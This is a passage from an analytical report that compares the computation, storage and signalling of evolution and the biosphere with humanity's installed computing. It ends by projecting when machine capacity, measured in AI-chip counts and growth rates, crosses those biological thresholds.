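Engineers could probably find intelligence with less computation than evolution used. Natural selection favors reproduction, which intelligence often hinders because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of the selection has also gone into unrelated contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could select for intelligence directly, with tests of gradually increasing difficulty, and avoid mutations known to be lethal. Cotra adds that animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

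Estimating how much all this would save is much harder. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's total, a saving of 5 orders leaves 31 doublings to go, a saving of 10 leaves 14, and a saving of 25 would mean that computers passed the requirement long ago. This range is too wide for us to predict from the evolutionary total when computing power will be sufficient.

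Cotra also makes an empirical argument that the total is too high. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. At her rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, that equals a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar learned to do much more than the earliest animals could. By the same measure, Grok 4's training equals 50 seconds of evolution. Present training methods are far more efficient than natural selection at producing some abilities. But language models have a large advantage because they learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

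Yampolskiy's examples suggest that artificial evolution can also be very inefficient. One system took 5,700 generations to write a program that printed "hi", and more than six million to write one that printed "I love all humans". He concludes that working programs are too far apart for small improvements to lead from one to another. This is a serious problem for evolving ordinary code, where one wrong character can break the whole program, but less so for neural networks, because small changes to their settings usually change their behaviour only slightly.

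### The cost of a world to evolve in

In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Nuño Sempere objects that engineers would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculate how much computation two of his examples would add. Hardware for the game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer simulation of the atmosphere used a machine with a peak of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, these rates give 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, a negligible addition to 10^41 FLOP.

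But this covers only one world, and Cotra counts 10^21 animals. If each world took as much computation as Minecraft, the worlds would take less computation than the neurons only if at least 50 million animals shared each one. Perhaps that is acceptable for nematodes. A commenter replying to Sempere thought the animals might only need to play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom likewise doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature.

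Simulating the environment realistically down to its molecules would take an absurd amount of computation. Ahuja and Schmidt report one blogger's estimate of 10^60 FLOP, which allows one FLOP per second for each atom. They think even that is probably much too low, because a simulation has to track how atoms interact.

Others have tried to avoid the problem by starting from energy. Ege Erdil, whose estimate Ahuja and Schmidt describe, began with the 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight the Earth receives each year. He converted this to bit erasures at the Landauer limit, then reduced the result by 11 orders of magnitude to account for factors including wasted energy and the inefficiency of real systems. Over a billion years, this gave 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replace the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body and get upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly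 below Cotra's estimate.

Those bounds look too low. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, a brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight could power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. If only a thousandth of the sunlight were available to life, the bound would still be 2 × 10^44. Energy bounds also apply only to what nature could have computed. Simulating a natural process on a computer may take much more energy than the process itself used.

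### Did evolution just get lucky?

All these totals assume that a second attempt on the same scale would probably succeed. Shulman and Bostrom consider two cases, one in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who wonders how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. We therefore can't infer which case is ours from the fact that intelligence evolved here, at least without further assumptions. If Earth was extremely lucky, repeating its 10^41 FLOP would almost certainly not produce intelligence.

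Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Suppose that a coin toss determines whether ten people or a thousand are created, and you are one of them. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence makes it a hundred times more likely that a thousand people were created than ten. The same reasoning overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers like us. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist. The odds of the toss stay even, and our existence is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

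The Self-Indication Assumption would save the argument, but it has a serious drawback. Anyone who gives even a small probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that would count under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

Some evidence about how much luck evolution needed comes from abilities that evolved more than once. We would find intelligence among our own ancestors however unlikely it was to evolve, so finding it in other lineages is more informative. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants developed similar abilities separately. This makes it unlikely that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals took extraordinary luck. It doesn't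 show much about how much luck it took to evolve neurons, which all these animals inherited, or to take the last step to human intelligence, which happened only once.

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that succeed before time *T* runs out, the share that finish by *t* is therefore

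(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to emerge on Earth, with roughly 1.1 billion habitable years left. If it required seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early would be (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 0.22, which is somewhat unusual. With a hundred steps, the chance would be less than one in a billion, so our luck can't have consisted of hundreds of improbable steps. But the timing limits only the number of hard steps and not how improbable each one was, so a single step with odds of 10^-1000 would still fit.

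Erdil estimated that this possibility should probably add no more than six orders of magnitude to Cotra's total. He used a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises about once per 10^20 planets, after about six hard steps. Engineers would need far less than 10^20 times as much computation to overcome those odds, because one long run is much more likely to succeed than many short ones of the same total length. With six hard steps, making a run *k* times as long multiplies its chance of success by about *k*^6, so a run 2,000 times as long could make up the factor of 10^20. With only three steps, it would have to be about five million times as long.

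Erdil also suggests that no correction may be needed, because the abilities that matter most evolved within the last 10 million years and Hanson's model puts hundreds of millions of years between hard steps. This argument helps engineers who can start with something like an ape's brain. But Cotra's calculation begins with the first neurons, and the 600 million years since then are long enough for a hard step or two.

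## Comparing stored and transmitted information instead

All the thresholds so far concern processing. Some authors instead compare how much information living things and machines store or send. Storage comparisons usually start with the total DNA estimate that Landenmark and colleagues used for their transcription rate.

### All the DNA on Earth

For each major group of organisms, they multiplied the number of cells by the average genome size. For bacteria and archaea they could take both figures from existing surveys. Nobody has counted plant cells, so they averaged four estimates of the world's plant biomass and divided by the mass of one cell:

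1.2 × 10^18 g / (2 × 10^-10 g per cell) × 6 × 10^9 base pairs ≈ 3.6 × 10^37 base pairs.

The table gives the main groups in megabases, or millions of base pairs. Fungi and single-celled organisms with a nucleus add less than 1 percent.

| Group | Cells | Megabases per genome | Megabases in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 6 × 10^27 | 5,958 | 3.6 × 10^31 |
| Bacteria and archaea | 5 × 10^30 | 3.2 | 1.6 × 10^31 |
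| Animals | 1.3 × 10^26 | varies by group | 4.2 × 10^29 |
| Viruses | 10^31 particles | 0.04 | 4.0 × 10^29 |
| **Total** | | | **5.3 × 10^31** |

The stated uncertainty is ±3.6 × 10^31 megabases. The paper also gives a plant cell count of 2.4 × 10^28, four times the number in the table. Adding the four biomass estimates instead of averaging them would produce this larger count. The mistake doesn't affect the DNA total.

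Landenmark and colleagues checked the total in three ways. The world's water would hold 1.4 × 10^31 megabases if it contained 10 micrograms of dissolved DNA per litre. The soil would hold 1.1 × 10^31 megabases if it contained 10 micrograms of DNA per gram. The total would be 5.9 × 10^31 megabases if DNA made up 3 percent of the Earth's 2,000 billion tonnes of organic carbon.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The main estimate leaves out DNA outside cells, which makes up most dissolved DNA. The water and soil figures omit the trunks and leaves of plants, although plants hold two thirds of the total. The carbon check includes them, but *The Woody Planet* cites a later survey that finds only 550 billion tonnes of carbon in all living things. With that figure, the carbon check gives 1.6 × 10^31.

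Later surveys lower the plant estimate most. The same survey puts plants at 450 billion tonnes of carbon, rather than the roughly 610 billion used in the table, and about 70 percent of that is wood. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90 percent of plant carbon as non-living wood. Without the wood, plants hold between 0.3 and 0.8 × 10^31 megabases of DNA. There may also be fewer microbes. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (Lingam, Frank and Balbi, 2023) uses a count of 1.2 × 10^30, about a quarter of the older figure. With both corrections, the total falls to about 10^31 megabases, a fifth of the original.

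Other errors make the total too low. Landenmark and colleagues assumed one copy of the genome in each plant cell, but the plants in their database average 2.9 copies, and many bacteria also carry several. The mass of a plant cell is a guess, scaled up from bacteria by assuming that plant cells are ten times as long. *The sizes of life* gives a 95 percent range for the biomass of the smallest organisms that spans two orders of magnitude. The original total may well be several times too high, but it's still usable for a projection that covers fifteen orders of magnitude.

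### When digital storage would catch up

Gillings and colleagues converted this total to bytes. At two bits per base pair, it comes to 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. By extrapolating from Hilbert and López's inventory, which ends in 2007, they put the world's digital storage at 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014. They took its growth rate to be 30 to 38 percent a year. If *g* is the growth rate, the time to the crossing is

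years = ln(1.325 × 10^37 / 5 × 10^21) / ln(1 + *g*) ≈ 35.5 / ln(1 + *g*).

At 38 percent this is 110 years, the figure they publish. At 30 percent it is 135.

Even the lower rate was probably too high to extrapolate, because Hilbert and López found that storage of all kinds grew by only 23 percent a year. Digital storage grew faster partly because it was replacing paper, film and tape. Gillings and colleagues report that its share of stored information rose from under 1 percent in the mid-1980s to over 99 percent, so it has almost nothing left to replace. At 23 percent a year, the wait would be about 170 years.

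Growth has since been even slower. The market-research firm IDC (2020) expected the world's installed storage to reach 6.8 zettabytes that year (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), and IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2022–2026* gives 7.9 zettabytes for 2021. Toshiba's *Storage Trends 2026* (2026) cites an IDC forecast of nearly 20 zettabytes by 2029, almost double the 2025 figure, which implies about 10 zettabytes in 2025. At the growth rates Gillings and colleagues used, the world would have had between 90 and 170 zettabytes by 2025. Their starting point may also have been too high, since IDC measures storage differently.

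Forecasts of future growth are also lower. The forecast doubling between 2025 and 2029 works out to about 19 percent a year. Monroe's *Like Nothing We've Ever Seen Before* (2025) covers only business and cloud storage, which he expects to grow from about 6.7 zettabytes in 2024 to 240 in 2050, or 15 percent a year. He doesn't think the industry can sustain its historical growth rate of 25 percent a year after 2030, because of manufacturing limits, cost and energy.

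| Starting point | Growth per year | Years to the crossing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014 | 38% | 110 | 2124 |
| 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014 | 30% | 135 | 2149 |
| 10^22 bytes in 2025 | 19% | 200 | 2225 |
| 10^22 bytes in 2025 | 15% | 250 | 2275 |

Using the lower DNA total of 10^31 megabases would make the last two dates only 10 to 12 years earlier. The growth rate matters much more, and even 15 percent a year may be optimistic. If the figures for 2021 and 2025 are comparable, storage grew by about 6 percent a year over that period. IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* (2026) reports in its mid-2026 data that the price per gigabyte in one part of the business market rose by a third in a single quarter. It forecasts that the capacity shipped in that part will fall this year.

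Much larger figures exist, but they usually measure data created rather than data stored. *Seagate*, from heise online, reports that data centres generated 72 zettabytes in 2020 and may generate 394 by 2028. Hard drive makers produce only one or two zettabytes of capacity a year, so most of that data cannot be stored.

Weight is another obstacle. A 30-terabyte hard drive weighs about 0.7 kilograms, so enough drives to hold 1.3 × 10^37 bytes would weigh about four times as much as the Moon. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that the DNA itself weighs 50 billion tonnes. Machines would need storage many orders of magnitude denser than today's to reach this threshold on Earth.

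Human memory is a much nearer threshold. Gillings and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^12 bytes for one brain, and digital storage per person was already close to that in 2014. But the synapse figures used earlier give 60 to 600 terabytes per brain, or about 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 bytes for everyone alive. That is 50 to 500 times the world's digital storage in 2025. If storage grows 19 percent a year, it would reach that range between about 2047 and 2060.

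### Copies and distinct genomes

Gillings and colleagues say that digital storage vastly exceeds what the DNA of a human adult could hold. But in the 2007 comparison given earlier, which is based on the same inventory, one adult's DNA holds more than all the world's storage devices. Both can be right, depending on whether we count one copy of the genome or the copies in every cell. One copy takes about 1.5 gigabytes, and a 70-kilogram adult has about 3 × 10^13 cells. Most of these are red blood cells, which have no DNA, but if a tenth of the cells carry the full genome, the body's DNA holds about 4.5 × 10^21 bytes. That is nearly half of the world's digital storage in 2025, though almost all of it is copies of the same 1.5 gigabytes.

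The biosphere total is repetitive in the same way. To estimate its distinct content, suppose that there are 10^12 species of microbes and 10^7 of everything else, and count one genome for each:

(10^12 × 3.2 × 10^6 + 10^7 × 6 × 10^9) / 4 ≈ 8 × 10^17 bytes.

This is less than one exabyte (10^18 bytes), so the world's storage in 2025 could hold it about 12,000 times over. Extrapolating Gillings and colleagues' growth rates back from 2014 puts this crossing in the 1980s, which is long ago even if the estimate is off by a decade or two.

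The number of microbial species is very uncertain. *Biodiversity restated* quotes a range of 10^6 to 10^23 for bacteria and archaea, and its preferred figure for soil alone is even higher. Digital storage would remain ahead if there were fewer than about 10^16 species. With 10^23 species, it would be millions of times behind, though each species would then have only about 50 million cells worldwide.

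| What is counted | Bytes | Compared with digital storage in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA in every cell | 1.3 × 10^37 | 10^15 times as much |
| One genome per organism | 4 × 10^36 | 4 × 10^14 times as much |
| One genome per person, humans only | 10^19 | a thousandth |
| One genome per species | 8 × 10^17 | about 1/12,000 |

A count of distinct information should remove duplicates on the machine side too. Monroe leaves out phones and home computers partly because data centres already hold backups of most of what is on them. But even if 99.9 percent of digital storage held copies, the remaining 0.1 percent would be about 12 times the total for one genome per species.

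Landenmark and colleagues considered counting only distinct genes and decided against it. They argue that every organism interacts with its surroundings in its own way, so even clones each contribute to the biosphere's information processing. A species also needs a minimum population to survive, so individuals with almost the same DNA help to preserve it. If an organism is redundant, they treat its DNA as a backup, which still occupies storage.

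The argument about interaction is a good reason to count both clones when measuring processing, but it doesn't show that the second clone stores anything new. A minimum population likewise makes the information safer without adding to it. A better reason to count copies is that figures for digital storage include backups. Counting every copy is therefore fair when comparing storage capacity.

However, these reasons are all about organisms, so none of them supports counting every cell of a tree. The world has about 3 trillion trees, according to *The Woody Planet*. One average plant genome for each would come to 4.5 × 10^21 bytes, less than half the world's digital storage. Counting by organism still hardly changes the biosphere's total, because each bacterium is an organism. The biosphere is far ahead of machines in storage only if we count each bacterium separately.

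### Information sent between living things

Lingam and colleagues estimated how much information living things send one another. They considered only bacteria and archaea, which signal by releasing molecules, and multiplied four factors:

*I* = *N* × *k* × *f* × *S*.

- ***N* = 7 × 10^29 cells.** This is 60 percent of the 1.2 × 10^30 in their source, roughly the share that live in biofilms, the dense layers that microbes form on surfaces.
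- ***k* = 6 neighbours per cell.** In a tightly packed flat layer, each cell touches six others.
- ***f* = 0.004.** They suppose that 40 percent of cells are active at any moment and that the active ones signal 1 percent of the time.
- ***S* = 10^-4 bits per second.** This is the rate between one pair of cells while they are signalling.

The product is 1.7 × 10^24 bits per second for the biosphere. The estimate for the technosphere, meaning all human technology taken as one system, is based on internet traffic, which was 3.8 × 10^14 bits per second in 2017. At the forecast growth of 26 percent a year, traffic would have reached about 1.2 × 10^15 bits per second by 2022, nine orders of magnitude below the biosphere. If that growth continued, it would match the biosphere's rate around 2113. Direct conversation adds very little. Eight billion people, each talking to ten others for a tenth of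 the time at 39 bits per second, exchange only about 3 × 10^11 bits per second.

The first two factors are fairly secure, but the signalling rate is less so because it comes from bacteria that researchers had engineered to transmit data. Other experiments with *E. coli* found rates up to a hundred times higher, but some of those measured how quickly a cell senses chemicals around it, which isn't communication. The weakest number is the 1 percent of the time that active cells spend signalling, for which Lingam and colleagues give no measured average. They say that both this and the signalling rate need more study. A hundredfold error in either would move the crossing by 20 years.

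Leaving out animals is harder to justify. Lingam and colleagues reason that microbes outnumber the cells of plants, animals and other eukaryotes about a thousandfold, so eukaryotes could send more only if each of their cells sent far more. Neurons do send far more than microbes. On the figures above, a microbe in a biofilm sends about two millionths of a bit per second, while a neuron with 1,000 synapses, firing once every ten seconds, delivers 100 signals per second. If 10^14 spikes reach synapses each second in one brain, eight billion people produce 8 × 10^23 signals per second, about half the microbial total at one bit each. Cotra's nematodes, at one signal per synapse per second, would add about 10^25 signals per second. Lingam and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, and including nervous systems would raise it about sevenfold and delay the crossing by about eight years.

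A larger problem is that the comparison counts different kinds of link on each side. The estimate assumes that a microbe communicates only with cells that touch it, while internet traffic excludes data sent between computers inside a data centre. Two chips in the same rack are a closer equivalent of two touching cells. Nvidia rates the links between neighbouring H100s at 900 gigabytes per second, or 7 × 10^12 bits per second for each chip. Ten million H100s using these links at full capacity would exchange 7 × 10^19 bits per second, roughly 60,000 times the internet traffic of 2022. Real chips use only part of that capacity, but at full use the gap between microbes and computers would shrink from nine orders of magnitude to between four and five, and closing it at 26 percent growth a year would take roughly half as long.

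## Estimating humanity's installed computing

Every comparison of processing rates also needs a total for the machines. This total, called *installed computing*, is the summed peak processing rate of all working computers, or of a stated class of them. Researchers estimate it from device counts, hardware spending, or electricity use.

### Devices, dollars and watts

Adding up devices is the most direct method:

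total = sum over all types of (devices in use × peak rate of each).

Hilbert and López built their inventory this way. It omits any type of device that nobody listed and depends on guesses about how long people keep old machines.

The spending method multiplies three numbers:

total = hardware spending per year × computing per dollar × years of use.

Dividing spending on hardware by the lowest price of computing gives a quick and useful upper limit, since people can't own more computing than they have paid for. The actual amount is lower because much of that spending goes on screens, storage and casings, and few buyers get the cheapest computing on the market.

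The electricity method is shorter still:

total = electrical power × operations per joule.

An estimate based on electricity use barely counts a phone in a pocket, which uses almost no electricity, while the other two methods count it at its full rate. The electricity-based estimate also requires an average efficiency, and processors differ in efficiency by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Estimates from 1986 to 2025

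| Year | Source | Operations per second | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Hilbert and López | 7.3 × 10^14 | General-purpose and application-specific |
| 1993 | Hilbert and López | 2.3 × 10^16 | Same |
| 2000 | Hilbert and López | 1.8 × 10^18 | Same |
| 2007 | Hilbert and López | 2 × 10^20 | Same |
| 2007 | Hilbert and López | 6.4 × 10^18 | General-purpose only |
| 2015 | AI Impacts | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 | All hardware |
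| 2025 | Lloyd and Reilly | 10^20 to 10^22 | All digital processors |

The growth rate of 58 percent a year applies to the figure of 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. The combined totals, which AI Impacts (2016) quotes from a later paper by Hilbert and López, also include the processors in modems, graphics cards and similar devices. Growth in these totals sped up from 63 percent a year between 1986 and 1993 to 95 percent a year between 2000 and 2007.

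AI Impacts used the spending method for 2015. It put the year's hardware spending at $300 billion to $1,500 billion, the cheapest computing at $3 for a billion FLOP/s, and the life of hardware at three years:

($300 to $1,500 billion / $3) × 10^9 FLOP/s × 3 ≈ 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Multiplying by three assumes that people bought as much computing in each of the two previous years as in the latest one. If purchases grow by a factor *g* each year, the three-year total is only 1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² times the latest year's purchases, or about twice as much at 58 percent growth. Faster growth therefore means a smaller total for the same spending. AI Impacts reduced its low end to 7.5 × 10^19 to allow for this and for buyers who pay more than the lowest price. It then raised the low end to 2 × 10^20, because the world was unlikely to have less computing in 2015 than Hilbert and López had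 found in 2007.

AI Impacts used the same reasoning about cost to reject a much higher estimate. Vipul Naik had extrapolated from Hilbert and López's work to get 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s for early 2014. At $1 per year for each billion FLOP/s, that much hardware would have cost between 13 and 1,300 percent of the world's annual output.

AI Impacts' range implies that computing grew by at most 25 percent a year after 2007, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier growth. The low end implies no growth at all, but only because AI Impacts took that number from the 2007 total. The discrepancy seems to come mainly from application-specific processors. General-purpose computing growing at 58 percent a year would have reached 2.5 × 10^20 by 2015, which is inside the range. If application-specific computing had kept growing at its earlier 86 percent, it would have reached almost 3 × 10^22 and, at GPU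 prices, cost a third of world output. Either its growth slowed sharply, or those processors' instructions were much cheaper than a GPU's FLOP and perhaps did less. AI Impacts now warns that its page is out of date and may have been wrong even for 2015.

Lloyd and Reilly multiplied 10 to 100 billion processors by a typical speed for each, and took 10^21 operations per second as their central figure. This method can underestimate the total, because a few very fast processors can outweigh all the others. When their paper appeared in May 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 10 million H100s. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, those chips alone had a peak of 10^22 FLOP/s, the top of Lloyd and Reilly's range and ten times their central figure.

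Lloyd and Reilly's electricity check didn't reveal this because they assumed 10^10 operations per joule. An H100 running at its peak on 700 watts performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. If a tenth of the 10^11 watts they allow for all computers went to such chips, the chips would perform 1.4 × 10^22 operations per second.

### Counting the AI chips

The best current data come from Epoch AI, which estimates quarterly sales of the main AI chips. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the company's reported revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. Because this method is itself based on spending, it doesn't independently confirm other spending-based estimates.

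Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive provide one good outside check on Epoch's model. He said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its underestimate of Blackwells matters more than its overestimate of the older chips because each Blackwell is more powerful.

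Other makers disclose less, and Amazon's total is the hardest to estimate. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) started from two large sites that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, which hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. They guessed that this was half of the total and settled on 2.5 million. Epoch AI says most estimates in its *AI Chip Sales* database could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

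Epoch AI converts each chip to *H100-equivalents* by dividing its peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Google's recent TPUv7 chip counts as 2.3. The chips in Epoch's quarterly table for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, after the stock had tripled in a year.

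We can project this total to the end of 2026. If the stock tripled to 20 million, buyers added about 13 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, 2026 adds about 33 million:

20 million + 2.5 × 13 million ≈ 53 million H100-equivalents.

Two newer figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips* fit this projection fairly well. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would turn 20 million H100-equivalents into 52 million. Google's chip supplier shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. The projection implies about 9 million for all makers in that quarter, so Google's share would be a little over a fifth, close to the one-fourth of the world's stock that it owned at the end of 2025.

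Not all of these chips are running yet, because data centres take time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million were working at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. At the end of 2026, 42 million would be working with a three-month delay and 33 million with a six-month delay. If 40 million are working, each at the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

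### Adding phones, PCs and other servers

Everything else can only be estimated roughly here. The table assumes round numbers for how many devices people have and how fast each runs in 16-bit arithmetic. Any row except the top one could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Class | Number working | Peak FLOP/s each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, as H100-equivalents | 4 × 10^7 | 10^15 | 4 × 10^22 |
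| Gaming graphics cards and consoles | 3 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Smartphones | 5 × 10^9 | 10^12 | 5 × 10^21 |
| Other PCs and tablets | 1.5 × 10^9 | 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Ordinary servers | 10^8 | 5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^20 |

On these assumptions, AI chips now supply about three quarters of the total. At the end of 2023 they supplied less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which was probably much less than phones, PCs and graphics cards supplied.

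Phones are the entry most likely to change this ranking. Each is counted at 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what its graphics processor can do, but many recent phones also contain an AI accelerator. Apple rates the one in its iPhone 15 Pro, from 2023, at 35 trillion operations per second. If all 5 billion phones had this accelerator and the rating is for 8-bit arithmetic, they would add about 9 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, twice as much as the AI chips in data centres. Most phones are cheaper or older, so the real addition must be far smaller, but it could still exceed the table's current figure for phones.

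### Does the electricity add up?

The International Energy Agency puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. To compare this with the chip count, we need the power each chip requires, including cooling, networking and the rest of the building. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent.

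It would be a mistake to multiply this by the 16 million chips working in December, because the agency's figure covers the whole year and the stock grew about threefold during it. The average for the year was nearer 10 million:

10^7 × 1,100 watts ≈ 11 gigawatts.

The chip count implies that AI used about a fifth of data-centre electricity in 2025, or somewhat less if the chips often ran below full power. That share looks possible. Ten times as many chips would have needed 110 gigawatts, twice what all the world's data centres used, so the true number can't be ten times Epoch's count. This check isn't precise enough to show whether the count is off by 50 percent.

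Working backwards from electricity to computing gives the same answer, provided the efficiency is right. Each chip performs 10^15 FLOP/s and uses 1,100 watts of the data centre's supply, which is about 9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. A fifth of 55 gigawatts supports about 10^22 FLOP/s, averaged over 2025. If all 55 gigawatts had gone to such chips, the world's data centres could have reached 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

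Allowing three months for installation, the projection above implies that about 26 million H100-equivalents were running by the middle of 2026. They would have needed about 29 gigawatts. A July guide listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power used by AI computing at "tens of gigawatts globally", about as much as New York state uses.

The projection is also consistent with expected spending on AI. An H100 cost around $31,000 in 2023 by Epoch's estimate, and the computing that a dollar buys has since grown by 49 percent a year. That suggests a price of roughly $10,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, or about $330 billion for the 33 million added. Epoch expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, though much of that pays for servers, networks and buildings rather than chips.

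### What can change the total

The estimate depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The H100's peak is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit rate, but only about 6.7 × 10^13 in the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers. The same 40 million H100-equivalents therefore have a combined peak of 8 × 10^22 operations per second at 8 bits and less than 3 × 10^21 at 64. The 64-bit figure is probably still too high, since some AI chips are much weaker at 64-bit work than an H100. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough to represent a synapse, so someone comparing machines with brains could reasonably use the 8-bit total. Using 16 bits is more cautious and only halves the estimate.

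Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so large training runs commonly achieve about a third to a half of their chips' peak rate. Chips answering users' questions often achieve a smaller share, because fetching the model from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Improvements in memory and communication can make chips more useful without raising their peak rate. Epoch found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents was therefore doubling about every five and a half months, compared with about every nine months for peak capacity.

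AI chips are expensive, so their owners try to keep them busy, while phones and PCs are nearly idle most of the time. If the world's phones, PCs and consoles averaged 1 percent of their peak, they would perform about 10^20 FLOP/s. AI chips' lead over these devices is therefore much larger in actual use than in the table of peak rates. As a rough guess, all machines together actually perform 10^22 FLOP/s, a fifth of the peak total.

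Epoch estimates that a chip lasts three to six years, but its cumulative sales figures do not subtract chips that owners may have scrapped. This makes little difference because most of the chips were sold recently. Even if every chip stopped working after exactly three years, the stock at the end of 2026 would lose only the 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold before 2024, about 3 percent of the total. Retired chips would make up a much larger share if sales stopped growing.

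"Humanity's computing" here means the world's total, whoever owns it. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which equals the top of AI Impacts' range for the whole world in 2015.

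The firms that own the chips often rent them out. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch's median estimates, or around 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably working. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, cloud services and the like. A comparison with nature should count all the chips, because who controls them doesn't affect how many operations they can perform, though it matters a great deal for what they will work on.

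### How fast the total is growing

AI computing is growing quickly because companies are spending more and also getting more for each dollar. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and multiplying by the 49 percent gain per dollar reproduces the observed growth in sales:

1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5 per year.

Spending can't keep growing this fast for very long. AI investment of $1 trillion a year is almost 1 percent of world output, and at 70 percent annual growth it would pass 10 percent in about five years. If spending levelled off, the computing sold each year would grow only as fast as chips improved, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

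The total stock of computing power grows a little more slowly than the stock of AI chips because it also includes phones and PCs. If AI chips grow 2.5-fold a year and everything else grows by 20 percent, the total doubles about every ten months over the next two years, and the doubling time then approaches nine months.

Extrapolating the old trend gives nearly the same figure. If general-purpose computing had kept growing at 58 percent a year from 2007, it would reach about 4 × 10^22 instructions per second in 2026. The agreement is partly luck, since most of the recent growth came from a kind of chip that hardly existed in 2007, and an instruction isn't the same as a 16-bit FLOP.

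The best single estimate of installed computing at the end of 2026 is 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s of peak 16-bit performance. A reasonable range is 2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23. The low end applies if installation is slow and Epoch has overcounted. The high end applies if every chip sold is running, Epoch has undercounted, and phones have far more computing power than the table shows. Installed computing doubles about every ten months as long as spending keeps rising at its present rate.

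## Dating the crossings and checking the energy they need

A stock of computing *S* that doubles every *T* years grows to *S* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. Setting this equal to a threshold *N* and solving for *t* gives

years to crossing = *T* × log₂(*N* / *S*).

The world's stock at the end of 2026 is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and it doubles about every ten months. For all human brains at the central estimate, this gives

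(10/12) × log₂(8 × 10^24 / (5 × 10^22)) = 0.83 × 7.3 ≈ 6.1 years,

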